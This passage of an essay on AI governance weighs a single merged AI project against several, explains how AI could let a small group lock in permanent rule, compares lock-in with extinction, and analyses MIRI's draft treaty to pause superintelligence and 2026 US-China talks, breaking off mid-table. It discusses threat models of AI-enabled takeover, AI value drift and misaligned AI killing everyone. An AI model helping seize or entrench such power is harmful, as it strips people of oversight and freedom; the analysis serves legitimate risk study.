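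People who favour one project say that it would make fewer dangerous launches and, without Western competitors, could take longer over each one. One set of trained models is also easier to protect from theft, particularly with the government's help. Supporters of several projects reply that one responsible company can protect everybody by finding and sharing a way to align AI, or by proving that the usual training methods are dangerous. Competition can also reward safety if customers can recognise it. But a good method helps only if the other companies use it, and one careless launch could cause a catastrophe.

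Pooling computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave time for a pause, but it might also lead China to merge its own projects, steal more aggressively or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. It would also be politically harder to slow down a project that the government had justified as a way to beat China.

Forethought sees concentration of power as the main argument against merging AI projects into one. Competing companies have a reason to sell their best systems widely and the expertise to expose one another's misconduct. A single project would lack both, and with only one President to deal with, it would become more closely tied to the government. It could be subject to checks and balances, but Forethought asks what would stop it from ignoring them once it was powerful enough.

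The table shows how the choice between one project and three depends on the two risks. It assumes that three projects carry a 5% chance that a small group takes over, and that every other survivor reaches the good secure state. The last two columns give the highest takeover risk at which one project is better.

| Chance of catastrophe with three projects | With one project | Limit if lock-in is worth 0.1 | Limit if lock-in is worth −1 |
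|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 10% | 25% | 14% |
| 19% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 9% | 3% | 11% | 8% |

If each project has an independent 10% risk, merging is worthwhile even if it makes a takeover almost five times as likely. If the three projects share all their flaws, as in the third row, merging is a mistake if it makes a takeover any more likely, because it removes no danger. If merging provoked China and raised the single project's risk from 10% to 15%, the limit would fall from 25% to 20%.

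Forethought tentatively concludes that merging AI projects is probably harmful, partly because it puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. It calls the question very unclear and says it could be wrong if governments cannot regulate a race between companies or protect several projects from theft, or if the danger from misaligned AI outweighs the danger from concentrated power.

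It also argues that how well either arrangement is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several. A central project might do only the pretraining and safety tests, then share its models with companies that would adapt and sell them. That would keep one stage of development free of racing while preserving many sellers. Alternatively, several projects could continue, but the leader would have to sell cheap access to nearly its best systems, or give competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. Such rules would limit how far one company could get ahead, though they would also put dangerous models in more hands.

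Forethought argues that AI development need not end up in a single project. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AI earns more than twice what it costs to build, a second company can still make a profit. Governments can also buy AI from private companies, as they buy aircraft, without merging the companies.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, now favours dividing power among more companies and countries as part of its plan for a delay to 2040, Axios reported. Rodriguez and Cox explain that the plan also aims to keep the arrangement reversible, which the committee in the slowdown ending never guaranteed.

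An international project is a possible middle way. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the concern that, after a large enough leap in AI, the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. Another Forethought note tentatively concludes that a joint project of several countries is feasible and desirable. One model is Intelsat, the American-led satellite consortium founded in 1964. Following it would mean treating AGI as commercial infrastructure with shared ownership and votes. If changing the AI's goals required the consent of many members, no single country could easily turn it to its own use. But the same rule could let one member stop the others from correcting a goal they had all found to be flawed.

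## How long a bad regime could last and what such a future is worth

A small group that used AI to take power might keep it for ten years or for millions of years. The earlier calculation counts the first case as a failed exit and the second as a bad lock-in. No dictatorship has come close to being permanent, so it helps to know why past ones ended and whether AI could remove those causes.

### Why past dictatorships ended

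The economist Bryan Caplan studied the worst cases in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and Caplan thinks he would probably have ruled for life if his foreign policy had been less aggressive. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but both systems softened under their successors. Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping turned towards markets within a few years of Mao's death. The Soviet Union took longer to change, but it ended in 1991 after Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control.

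The Soviet and Chinese Communist regimes changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because of poverty. Caplan points out that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

Those leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it would then stop learning from other countries and fall behind until they could remove it. A totalitarian state therefore has to expose its future leaders to the outside world to keep up with its rivals, but doing so threatens the loyalty it needs to last. This dilemma would disappear under a single totalitarian world government, because there would be no freer countries for its leaders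 to see and no rivals to keep up with. It would also weaken if a few equally stagnant dictatorships divided the world, as in Orwell's *1984*.

Caplan expects better surveillance to make little difference to how long a bad regime lasts, because the main threat to it comes from secret sceptics within the ruling party. He worries more about genetic selection for obedience, medicine that keeps a dictator alive indefinitely, and brain scans that could expose those sceptics.

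The evidence is thin and mixed. Caplan concedes that these regimes' histories are so interconnected that they amount to roughly one data point. An unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggested that the average dictator would last only four years longer if nobody aged, evidently because most lose power in some other way before old age matters. The two findings are compatible, because Stalin and Mao were unusually secure, and a longer life helps a ruler nobody can remove far more than one likely to fall in the next coup.

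Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowered the estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and raised it to 25% if only one country remains. He doubted that a country with a breakthrough in AI could use it to subjugate the rest, because modern communications would spread the technology too quickly. Today's AI companies have only short leads over one another, which supports his view, but a sudden leap in AI ability would count against it.

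### Three steps to a permanent regime

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could remove each of the usual causes of a regime's collapse. They assume the AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The table lists the main causes they discuss and what might remove each one.

| What ended past regimes | Example | What might remove it |
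|---|---|---|
| Foreign pressure | Germany's defeat in 1945 | One dominant power or a world government |
| Death and succession | The changes after Mao's death | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI rulers |
| New technology | The printing press, which helped Protestantism spread | A lead too large for any invention to overturn |
| Revolt from within | Coups that soldiers join or refuse to stop | Soldiers and officials replaced by loyal AI |

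The argument has three steps, and the first is to store the regime's values exactly. Writing preserves only part of what the writer thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. But an institution could store a whole mind, either a human brain running as software or an AI that had spent years learning what the founders wanted, and consult it about each new case.

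Errors need not build up, because the institution can keep several copies and use the version that most of them share. Suppose each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage each year, and the institution repairs damaged copies annually. With three copies, the chance that most are damaged in the same year is 0.03%. With eleven, the chance that this ever happens in a million years is about 0.04%. Human tradition is much less reliable. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on a value intact, the value would have about a 2% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

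The next step is to build AI systems that carry out those values. A dominant regime would face an easier alignment problem than today's companies. It could manage with roughly human-level AI, spend as long as it liked on tests, and forbid faster or more capable systems it did not trust. It would also accept AI that mostly shared its values, since the alternative is to hand power to generations of people who might not share them at all.

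These systems would have to learn about a changing world, and learning might alter their goals. To guard against this, the regime could restart an unaltered copy of the original for every important decision, let older versions check newer ones, and give several copies the same evidence in different orders to see whether they agreed. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

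The last step is to protect the institution from destruction. The institution could scatter copies of its systems and supplies around the world, so that no local disaster could destroy them all. Humanity could expect to last about a million years if it faced only natural disasters. Machines would be much harder to destroy, because they don't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid blocked the sun.

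Rebels would face an institution that controlled far more AI systems than there were people. In 2022, hardware with perhaps the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person constantly would cost about $88,000 a year. If the price fell a hundredfold, it would cost under $900. Finnveden and his co-authors doubt that a regime would need such constant surveillance, since it would mainly have to stop people from building powerful weapons or leaving for parts of space it did not control.

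They consider the storage and protection steps solid, but are less certain that AI would keep pursuing the right goals. They are especially confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth, because it could halt all progress. Lasting billions or trillions of years would require space travel, and the regime might meet aliens or physical events that nobody has predicted. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

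These claims are about what is feasible, and they assume a regime that already has overwhelming military and economic power. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime must keep its yearly risk of collapse below about 0.07%. For a million years, the limit is a thousand times lower. No institution has shown that it can do this, so the argument depends on reasoning about technology that does not yet exist.

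### Reasons to doubt that it would last

Holden Karnofsky argued on his blog Cold Takes that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of that argument (Karnofsky). He agrees that technology could end ageing, generational change, natural disruption and the everyday disorder that limits a government's control. But he thinks it would not obviously end competition, since a government with complete control at home could still lose a war.

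The economist Robin Hanson had objected, in Karnofsky's summary, that competition would fill the future with beings that work almost constantly just to survive. Competition would keep such a world from having a permanent ruler, but the world could still be permanently bad.

Karnofsky gives three reasons why military competition might end anyway. The first country to develop very advanced AI could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months. The great powers might divide up the galaxy and promise not to attack one another. Or settlements in space might turn out to be much easier to defend than to conquer. He says he is far from confident about any of this, and that most of his case would hold without lock-in.

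The possibility that AI values will drift is harder to dismiss. Copies and majority votes protect against random errors, but all the copies would share any flaw in the original design. If the same argument persuaded every copy to abandon the regime's founding ideas, a vote would not help. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that a cautious regime could keep its systems from meeting such arguments, if necessary by halting progress in philosophy and even in technology. This would work for a regime content to stagnate on Earth, but one that wanted to learn and grow would have to accept some risk that its values would change, which is encouraging if those values were bad.

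A regime also has to want permanence, and Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution that even its founders could never change. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the careers advice group 80,000 Hours judges a lasting totalitarian regime not particularly likely, because it would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance at home and abroad.

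But rulers might gain permanent power without planning to. MacAskill calls one way this could happen "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years can use them to make itself secure for another twenty, then use the twenty to prepare for the next forty. If each period were twice as long as the last and the government had a 10% chance of losing power in each, it would have about a 48% chance of lasting a thousand years and a 17% chance of lasting a million. If the risk instead started at 10% and halved with each period, it would have an 81% chance of never losing power.

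Ordinary dictators already try to use each period of rule to secure the next, and they mostly fail because their problems grow along with their ambitions. For a regime to last this way, each period would have to produce better tools for the next, which AI research might make possible. If it did, whether a dictatorship was temporary or locked in would depend less on the first takeover than on what the rulers did in the following decade.

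Karnofsky notes that a society that rejects lock-in can reconsider every year, while a few years of favouring it could make it permanent. Even a small yearly chance of lock-in adds up, as it does with extinction, so an open society could last only if that chance fell towards zero. A society that achieved this would already have made one part of its constitution almost impossible to change.

### The value of the future if humanity survives

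How bad a lock-in would be depends on what humanity could have had instead, as well as on how long it lasts. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) asks whether humanity will survive this century without an existential catastrophe and, if it does, how much of the best feasible future it will achieve. Discussions of extinction usually merge these two questions. Multiplying the probability of survival by the expected share of the best feasible future achieved after survival gives the expected value of the future.

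MacAskill gives an example with an 80% chance of survival and a future that, given survival, is only 10% as good as it could be. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all risk to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the risk to survival.

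The ratio depends heavily on the inputs.

| Chance of survival | Quality of the future given survival | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points |
| 80% | 90% | 18 points | 8 points |

The first two rows use MacAskill's numbers. The last row assumes that futures in which humanity survives are usually almost as good as the best one. Survival is then the more valuable goal, so his case depends on the claim that these futures are usually much worse than the best one.

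MacAskill and Moorhouse defend that claim by arguing that a near-best future, one with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, is a narrow target. They compare reaching it to sailing to an uninhabited island. A ship might arrive because the island is large and close, because the crew navigates well, or because it can send out several boats. They think the target is small partly because a future's value may be the product of several factors, so that a serious mistake about any one of them ruins the result. With five factors, a society that scored 60% on each would reach 8% of the possible value. They also doubt that future people will steer towards the target on their own. Even a free, rich and peaceful world might waste most of its potential through a moral error that few of its citizens noticed.

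MacAskill says the best argument against this outlook is that nobody knows how to improve the distant future reliably. People can agree that a pandemic would be bad and work to prevent it, but they disagree about what an excellent civilisation would look like. He therefore places work on improving the future in the same range of importance as preventing extinction, not above it. His estimates of the future's quality also rest on much less evidence than estimates of survival, since no survey or historical record can show what fraction of the best feasible future a society has achieved.

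Sceptics add that the effects of anything short of extinction will fade over time, as the effects of most old laws and wars have. *Persistent Path-Dependence* answers that the causes of past change may be about to end, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably only until it settles into a slot. Besides AI that enforces a constitution, MacAskill lists other developments that could prevent change, such as people who never die, rulers who can choose the beliefs of later generations or fix their own, and settlements in space that nobody can conquer.

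He estimates that the variance in the value of the future, which measures how widely the possible futures differ, will fall by about a third this century. It would fall to zero if events before 2100 settled everything, and would stay the same if none of them mattered in the long run. He thinks most of the fall will come from events other than extinction or an AI takeover, such as the creation of a lasting world order. Those events would therefore remove more than a sixth of today's variance. He states the estimate as his own view and does not derive it, so it is best read as a rough statement of how much he thinks is at stake.

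### Whether futures are either good or worthless

Bostrom has long defended a simpler rule, Maxipok. It tells people who want to do the most good to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any future without an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) tests the rule on a world where terrorists could soon use engineered diseases to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5% less valuable at every point afterwards.

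The change in expected value has two parts. If *P* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future when people do avoid it, then moving from a baseline *b* to an action *x* changes the expected value by

(*Pₓ* − *P_b*) × *K_b* + *Pₓ* × (*Kₓ* − *K_b*)

If the future without the government is worth 1, forming the government gains 0.01 by reducing extinction risk and loses 0.05 by making the future less valuable, for a net loss of 0.04. Maxipok still favors forming it because the rule counts only the reduction in extinction risk. The government would be worthwhile if the extinction risk were above 5%.

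Maxipok would still be a good guide if almost every future were either close to worthless or close to some very high value. Bostrom has suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would converge on the best path over time. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might work out what is morally valuable and not care, or might refuse to listen to any argument that could change the regime's goals. A wealthy society could also spend its resources on building endless temples to a favoured god.

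A more persuasive defence is that value has a ceiling and an ordinary good future would be close to it. Most people would call a world of a hundred billion happy, free and peaceful people wonderful. They would not accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a small chance of something even better, and Forethought shares that intuition. On this view, MacAskill's 10% is far too low and the last row of the table above is closer to the truth.

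Forethought argues that even if goodness has a limit, suffering does not, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. If goodness stops growing once one solar system is happy while badness keeps growing, even a minuscule chance of suffering across the roughly 10²² star systems within reach would outweigh all the good, and humanity's survival would be bad on average. Few people who believe goodness has a limit would accept that conclusion. They could avoid it by limiting badness too, or by refusing to let tiny probabilities decide the matter, but either choice means giving up some intuition about vast amounts of suffering.

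Another defence of Maxipok is that the best uses of resources are thousands of times better than ordinary ones, so anything less is close to worthless. Forethought is undecided about this claim but argues that it would not justify Maxipok even if true. If different groups divided up space, some might use their shares superbly and others badly, leaving the total value somewhere in the middle. Changing the shares would then change the value of the future without preventing any catastrophe. This seems right if several groups keep power permanently. The argument is weaker if one group takes everything, which the gamble often risks.

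### Three ways to rank a bad lock-in against extinction

A permanent global dictatorship is an existential catastrophe under the usual definition, so many writers consider it nearly as bad as extinction. People would still live under it, and some might be happy, but humanity would lose nearly all of what it could have achieved. On the earlier scale, such a regime might be worth 0.1 or less.

Other regimes would be much better than extinction. The strong world government in Forethought's example keeps 95% of the future's value. Caplan, who fears world government, accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action. He also notes that a future dictatorship might need little violence, because drugs or genetic engineering could make people want what their rulers want. MacAskill expects something similar if rulers can design their subjects.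 Whether that would be a better outcome depends on whether contentment chosen by someone else is worth as much as your own.

Caplan also raises the possibility that an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become world dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and so more likely to torture enemies for entertainment. A future can be worse than nothing even if most of it is happy. Suppose four-fifths of a future contains happiness and one-fifth contains equally intense suffering. If the two count equally, the future is worth 0.6 on a scale where universal happiness is worth 1. MacAskill's personal estimate, from unpublished work, is that suffering should count four to ten times as much as happiness. If it counts five times as much, the same future is worth −0.2.

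These rankings partly describe different regimes, so one person could hold all three. Each has different implications for whether to take the gamble. The table uses the earlier example, in which the gamble has a 20% chance of lock-in and waiting is worth 0.5. The last column covers a country that is certain a rival will impose a permanent regime unless the country launches first, and assumes that a launch leads either to the good secure state or to extinction.

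| Ranking of the lock-in | Value | Worth of the gamble | Extinction risk worth running to stop a rival's lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well worth having | 0.6 | 0.54 | Up to 40% |
| Nearly as bad as extinction | 0.1 | 0.44 | Up to 90% |
| Worse than extinction | −1 | 0.22 | Any |

Fear of lock-in makes people more cautious when their own gamble might cause it, but more reckless when they expect someone else to cause it. A government that sees its rival's rule as almost as bad as extinction could convince itself to accept an AI launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone. It would probably not consider that its own victory might produce a regime just as bad.

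The 90% figure also assumes that the rival's regime would be permanent. Suppose that it has only a 20% chance of lasting, and that otherwise it falls and leaves the world with prospects worth 0.5. Letting the rival win is then worth 0.42, and the highest acceptable risk of extinction drops from 90% to 58%. Governments tend to exaggerate the strength of their enemies, and past regimes that looked unshakeable have often softened after a leader died. Anyone who justifies a dangerous launch by the threat of a rival's permanent tyranny should therefore have good evidence that it would be permanent.

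Averaging over the rankings does not settle the question, because the worst one dominates the average. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and someone gives a 50% chance to a lock-in worth 0.1, 40% to one worth 0.6 and 10% to one worth −3. The average is just below zero, so the prospect is slightly worse than extinction, even though there is a 90% chance that the regime would be better than extinction. A small change in the probability of the worst case matters more than a large change in how good the milder regimes are.

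Extinction may not be worth exactly 0 either. MacAskill thinks that if people died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of space. On those figures, the chance that it stays empty is at most about a quarter. If these successors did as well as people would have, human extinction would lose at most that quarter of the future's expected value, and even a fairly mild tyranny might be a greater loss. This reasoning mostly fails for the gamble on superintelligence, because an AI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation and leave no room for another.

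### Arrangements that people can still change

A mediocre arrangement is worth more if people can improve it later. Suppose a secure state would be worth 0.3 if nobody could ever change it. If people keep it open to change, they might raise its value to 0.9 or let it decay into a regime worth 0.1. Improvement would add 0.6 and decay would take away 0.2, so keeping it open is better unless decay is more than three times as likely as improvement.

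MacAskill would aim for "viatopia", a society in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions slowly and keep many futures possible. He thinks committing now to any particular vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake, given how much people still have to learn. Dictators tend to learn less, because nobody forces them to answer objections. Rulers who design the next generation to share their opinions could also stop moral progress by accident, since it may depend on young people who disagree with their elders.

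Forethought recommends putting time limits on commitments. Major treaties, especially on space or the rights of AI systems, could lapse unless governments renewed them. Countries could agree to temporarily ban claims on resources beyond Earth, so that whoever is richest or strongest at the start does not keep them forever. Time limits help only while somebody is strong enough to refuse renewal.

Lock-in can also protect good things. Most people would welcome a permanent ban on slavery, or on weapons that could kill everyone. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. An AI that enforced free elections could use the same methods as one that enforced a dictator's will. Such an AI could also reassure rivals who don't trust each other's promises, since both could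 inspect it before giving it power.

Almost everyone believes their own values are the good ones. MacAskill points out that refusing to lock in your values can look morally reckless, because fascists might take over later. Fascists can make the same argument about democrats. People who think some regimes would be far worse than extinction also have more reason to close off the future. If the decayed regime in the example were worth −1 instead of 0.1, keeping the future open would be worthwhile only if improvement were more than twice as likely as decay. These people could get most of the protection they want by permanently forbidding a few terrible things, such as torture and hereditary rule over the whole world, and leaving everything else for later generations to decide.

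## A pause or treaty that leaks, or hardens into permanent control

Refusing the gamble means waiting, and waiting only works if rivals wait too. Most people who reject the gamble therefore want a treaty to halt the race for superintelligence. A treaty can also fail, half succeed or turn into a bad regime, so a fair comparison has to consider those outcomes as carefully as the ways the gamble can go wrong.

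### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI's governance team, is one of the most detailed proposals. It includes a full draft agreement with a commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. An Executive Council, initially made up of only those two countries, would set policy by consensus, and a technical body would run inspections and update the limits.

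The main limit is on the computation used to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would have to submit their code and data, use only approved techniques and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep using their existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The 10^24 ceiling is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose it because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computation.

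Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a monitored facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the monitored level and two years to reach the banned one. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

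Some research would also stop, including work on better methods for training general-purpose AI, on training spread over many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Work on specialised AI, such as for medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue. To check compliance, officials would interview former AI researchers, place auditors in risky organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep track of.

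If a country or company broke the rules, members would normally start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", such as sabotaging a project by hacking, seizing its chips or bombing its data centre. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and stop once the threat was gone, and it could not annex territory or try to change the regime. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but that promise would not bind a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty.

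A weakness of the draft's inspection rules is that the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council had called for the inspection unanimously. In 1946 Baruch insisted on removing this kind of veto, which made agreement harder. The draft keeps the veto and relies on each power's own spies to catch the other. If they found a violation, the only remedy left might be an attack, much as in the standoff of mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe.

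The treaty would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include several years of success in solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. The council would hold a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the will to sign such a treaty today and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency.

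### Pauses that fail

Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, but gives no probabilities for them. The paper's calculations favour launching within a few years for the sake of people now alive.

Several of these failures would let the race continue and make a later pause harder to get. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If governments ignore the warnings and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop listening to the people who gave them. That would often be unfair, because even if the yearly chance of catastrophe were 10%, three years would pass without one 73% of the time. A campaign might also produce regulation that adds paperwork without reducing the danger, draw governments' attention to how valuable the technology is, push some activists into violence,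 or unite the AI companies against safety researchers.

MIRI and Bostrom disagree about when to pause. Judging by his timing model, Bostrom would wait until a system is finished and pause before its developers deploy it. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to stop before anybody has trained a dangerous system. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones. Checking whether a data centre is training a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing AI isn't doing dangerous research.

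The disagreement depends partly on who holds the finished system. A cautious developer with a safe lead could follow Bostrom's advice. If several rivals were close to the same point, each might fear the others would deploy first, and someone could steal the system during the pause. An early halt avoids these risks, but researchers would then have to study weaker systems and hope the lessons carried over.

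### Pauses that leak

A pause might hold in some places while work continued in others. Bostrom warns that AI development could move underground or to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative countries. A treaty that exempted national security would push development into the military, where there is less public oversight and a greater danger that a small group could use AI to seize power. Countries might cheat, or accuse one another of cheating until fighting broke out.

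MIRI's draft covers military data centres but allows them less intrusive checks. Scher and colleagues admit that countries might see such differences as unfair. Smaller sites are also harder to detect. Intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000, but they might struggle with 1,000, and clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

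Better algorithms would make small sites more dangerous every year. According to Scher and colleagues, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by two-thirds each year. If that continued through a five-year halt on large training runs, a task that needed 16 chips at the start would need about a fifteenth of one chip by the end. Bostrom fears that such a build-up of unused computing power and algorithms would make AI advance explosively when the pause ended. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. Even if research in secret or abroad reduced the computing needed by a factor of only 1.5 a year, about two chips could do the work of the original 16 after five years.

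Supporters of a treaty reply that a leaky pause still gains time. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by the United States and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years.

The value of that time depends on who might launch during it. Suppose a launch today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Suppose also that a secret project might launch first, with a 40% risk because it works in a hurry and without outside checks. The table shows the total chance of catastrophe if the treaty countries launch when the pause ends.

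| Yearly chance of a secret launch | Five-year pause | Ten-year pause | Twenty-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 7% | 2% |
| 2% | 15% | 13% | 15% |
| 5% | 18% | 20% | 27% |
| 10% | 23% | 28% | 35% |

With a 2% leak, a pause of any of these lengths is better than launching at once. At 5%, a five-year pause helps a little and a ten-year pause gains nothing. At 10%, all three pauses do harm. A leaky pause can therefore be useful, as supporters say, but a longer one needs much tighter enforcement, which risks permanent control.

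### Control that hardens

Bostrom also fears that the system for enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarian rule. A short pause could also become a permanent ban. He compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. Whoever controls the launch date might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and each new group of leaders could make the same choice. Competition would normally prevent endless delay, but a tightly enforced global treaty would remove it.

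If people remained free, a permanent ban would be much less bad than a permanent tyranny, because a later generation could lift the ban. But it would leave every other danger in place, so it would not be a secure state.

Bostrom had considered the case for global control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that such balls exist, and that humanity will eventually draw one unless it gets much better at policing individuals and governing relations between countries. If anybody could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, for example, a few violent people could destroy civilisation, and ordinary policing could not stop all of them in time.

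Bostrom's example of the necessary control was a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones and AI alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. He claimed only that the chance that a black ball exists is a reason to want surveillance and global governance, and that a higher chance makes the reason stronger. He also discussed the dangers of both, though some readers took the panopticon as a plan.

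Critics argue that such a system would create the kind of danger it was meant to prevent. A state that could watch everyone could stay in power without stopping pandemics, and might even cause one to protect its power. Governments often serve small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense, as many do with farm subsidies, and more power would not make them wiser. An AI trained on recordings of everyone's lives and able to send armed police to anyone's door would also be extremely dangerous if its goals were wrong. The critics would prefer vaccines, protective equipment and other defences that many people can develop independently.

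Defenders reply that a technology counts as a black ball only if those defences fail. Discovering a weapon and its antidote together would not make anyone safe at first, because an attacker might need to succeed only once, while vaccines have to reach people everywhere. Defenders also say strict surveillance might be necessary only for certain activities and for a limited time. This weakens the case for permanent control more than it eases the worry about abuse, because the people running the system would decide when the emergency was over.

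MIRI's draft treaty calls for much less surveillance than a panopticon. Inspectors would watch chips, chip factories and a fairly small group of researchers, because training a powerful AI still takes thousands of specialised chips. Keeping surveillance this limited depends on the research ban. If anyone could train a superintelligence on a home computer, it would be what Bostrom calls a black ball, and enforcement would require watching everybody. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. If a treaty failed to hold back research, governments would therefore have to choose between giving up and moving towards the panopticon.

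They also argue that the present race carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first aligned superintelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who worries only about the treaty's inspectors. But a treaty postpones the question of who will control superintelligence, so it reduces that danger only if countries use the time to agree on an answer.

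Another possible protection is an expiry date, which Forethought recommends for major treaties in general. An expiry date makes it harder for a ban to become permanent by inertia, but it also gives each side a reason to stockpile chips for the day the treaty ends, and that day may come before anyone has solved the safety problem. MIRI's draft deals with stockpiling by letting the council cap the world's yearly chip production. It ties the treaty's end to safety conditions instead of a date, which protects better against a premature launch than against a permanent ban. Governments could also suspend only their largest training runs for a few months or years while inspectors confirmed that the data centres were idle.

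### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The United States and China, which MIRI's draft would put in charge, agreed to much less in September 2026, when they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which describe a forum "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The American statement calls the subject "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese one calls it AI.

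They went slightly further in November, when Trump and Xi met in China. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement after the talks included this, so neither side has a text to check the other against. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

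None of these agreements limits how powerful an AI anyone may build. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. But pressure for limits was growing. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, a co-author of the mutual sabotage strategy and now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

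### When the gamble becomes acceptable again

The gamble in the earlier example was worth 0.44 after counting failure and lock-in. Suppose a treaty is worth 0.9 if it holds until a launch is safe. Anyone who assumed the treaty would work would easily reject the gamble. The next table gives illustrative chances for four possible outcomes of the treaty.

| Outcome | Value | Good odds | Middling odds | Poor odds |
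|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty holds until a launch is safe | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| It fails early and the race resumes | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
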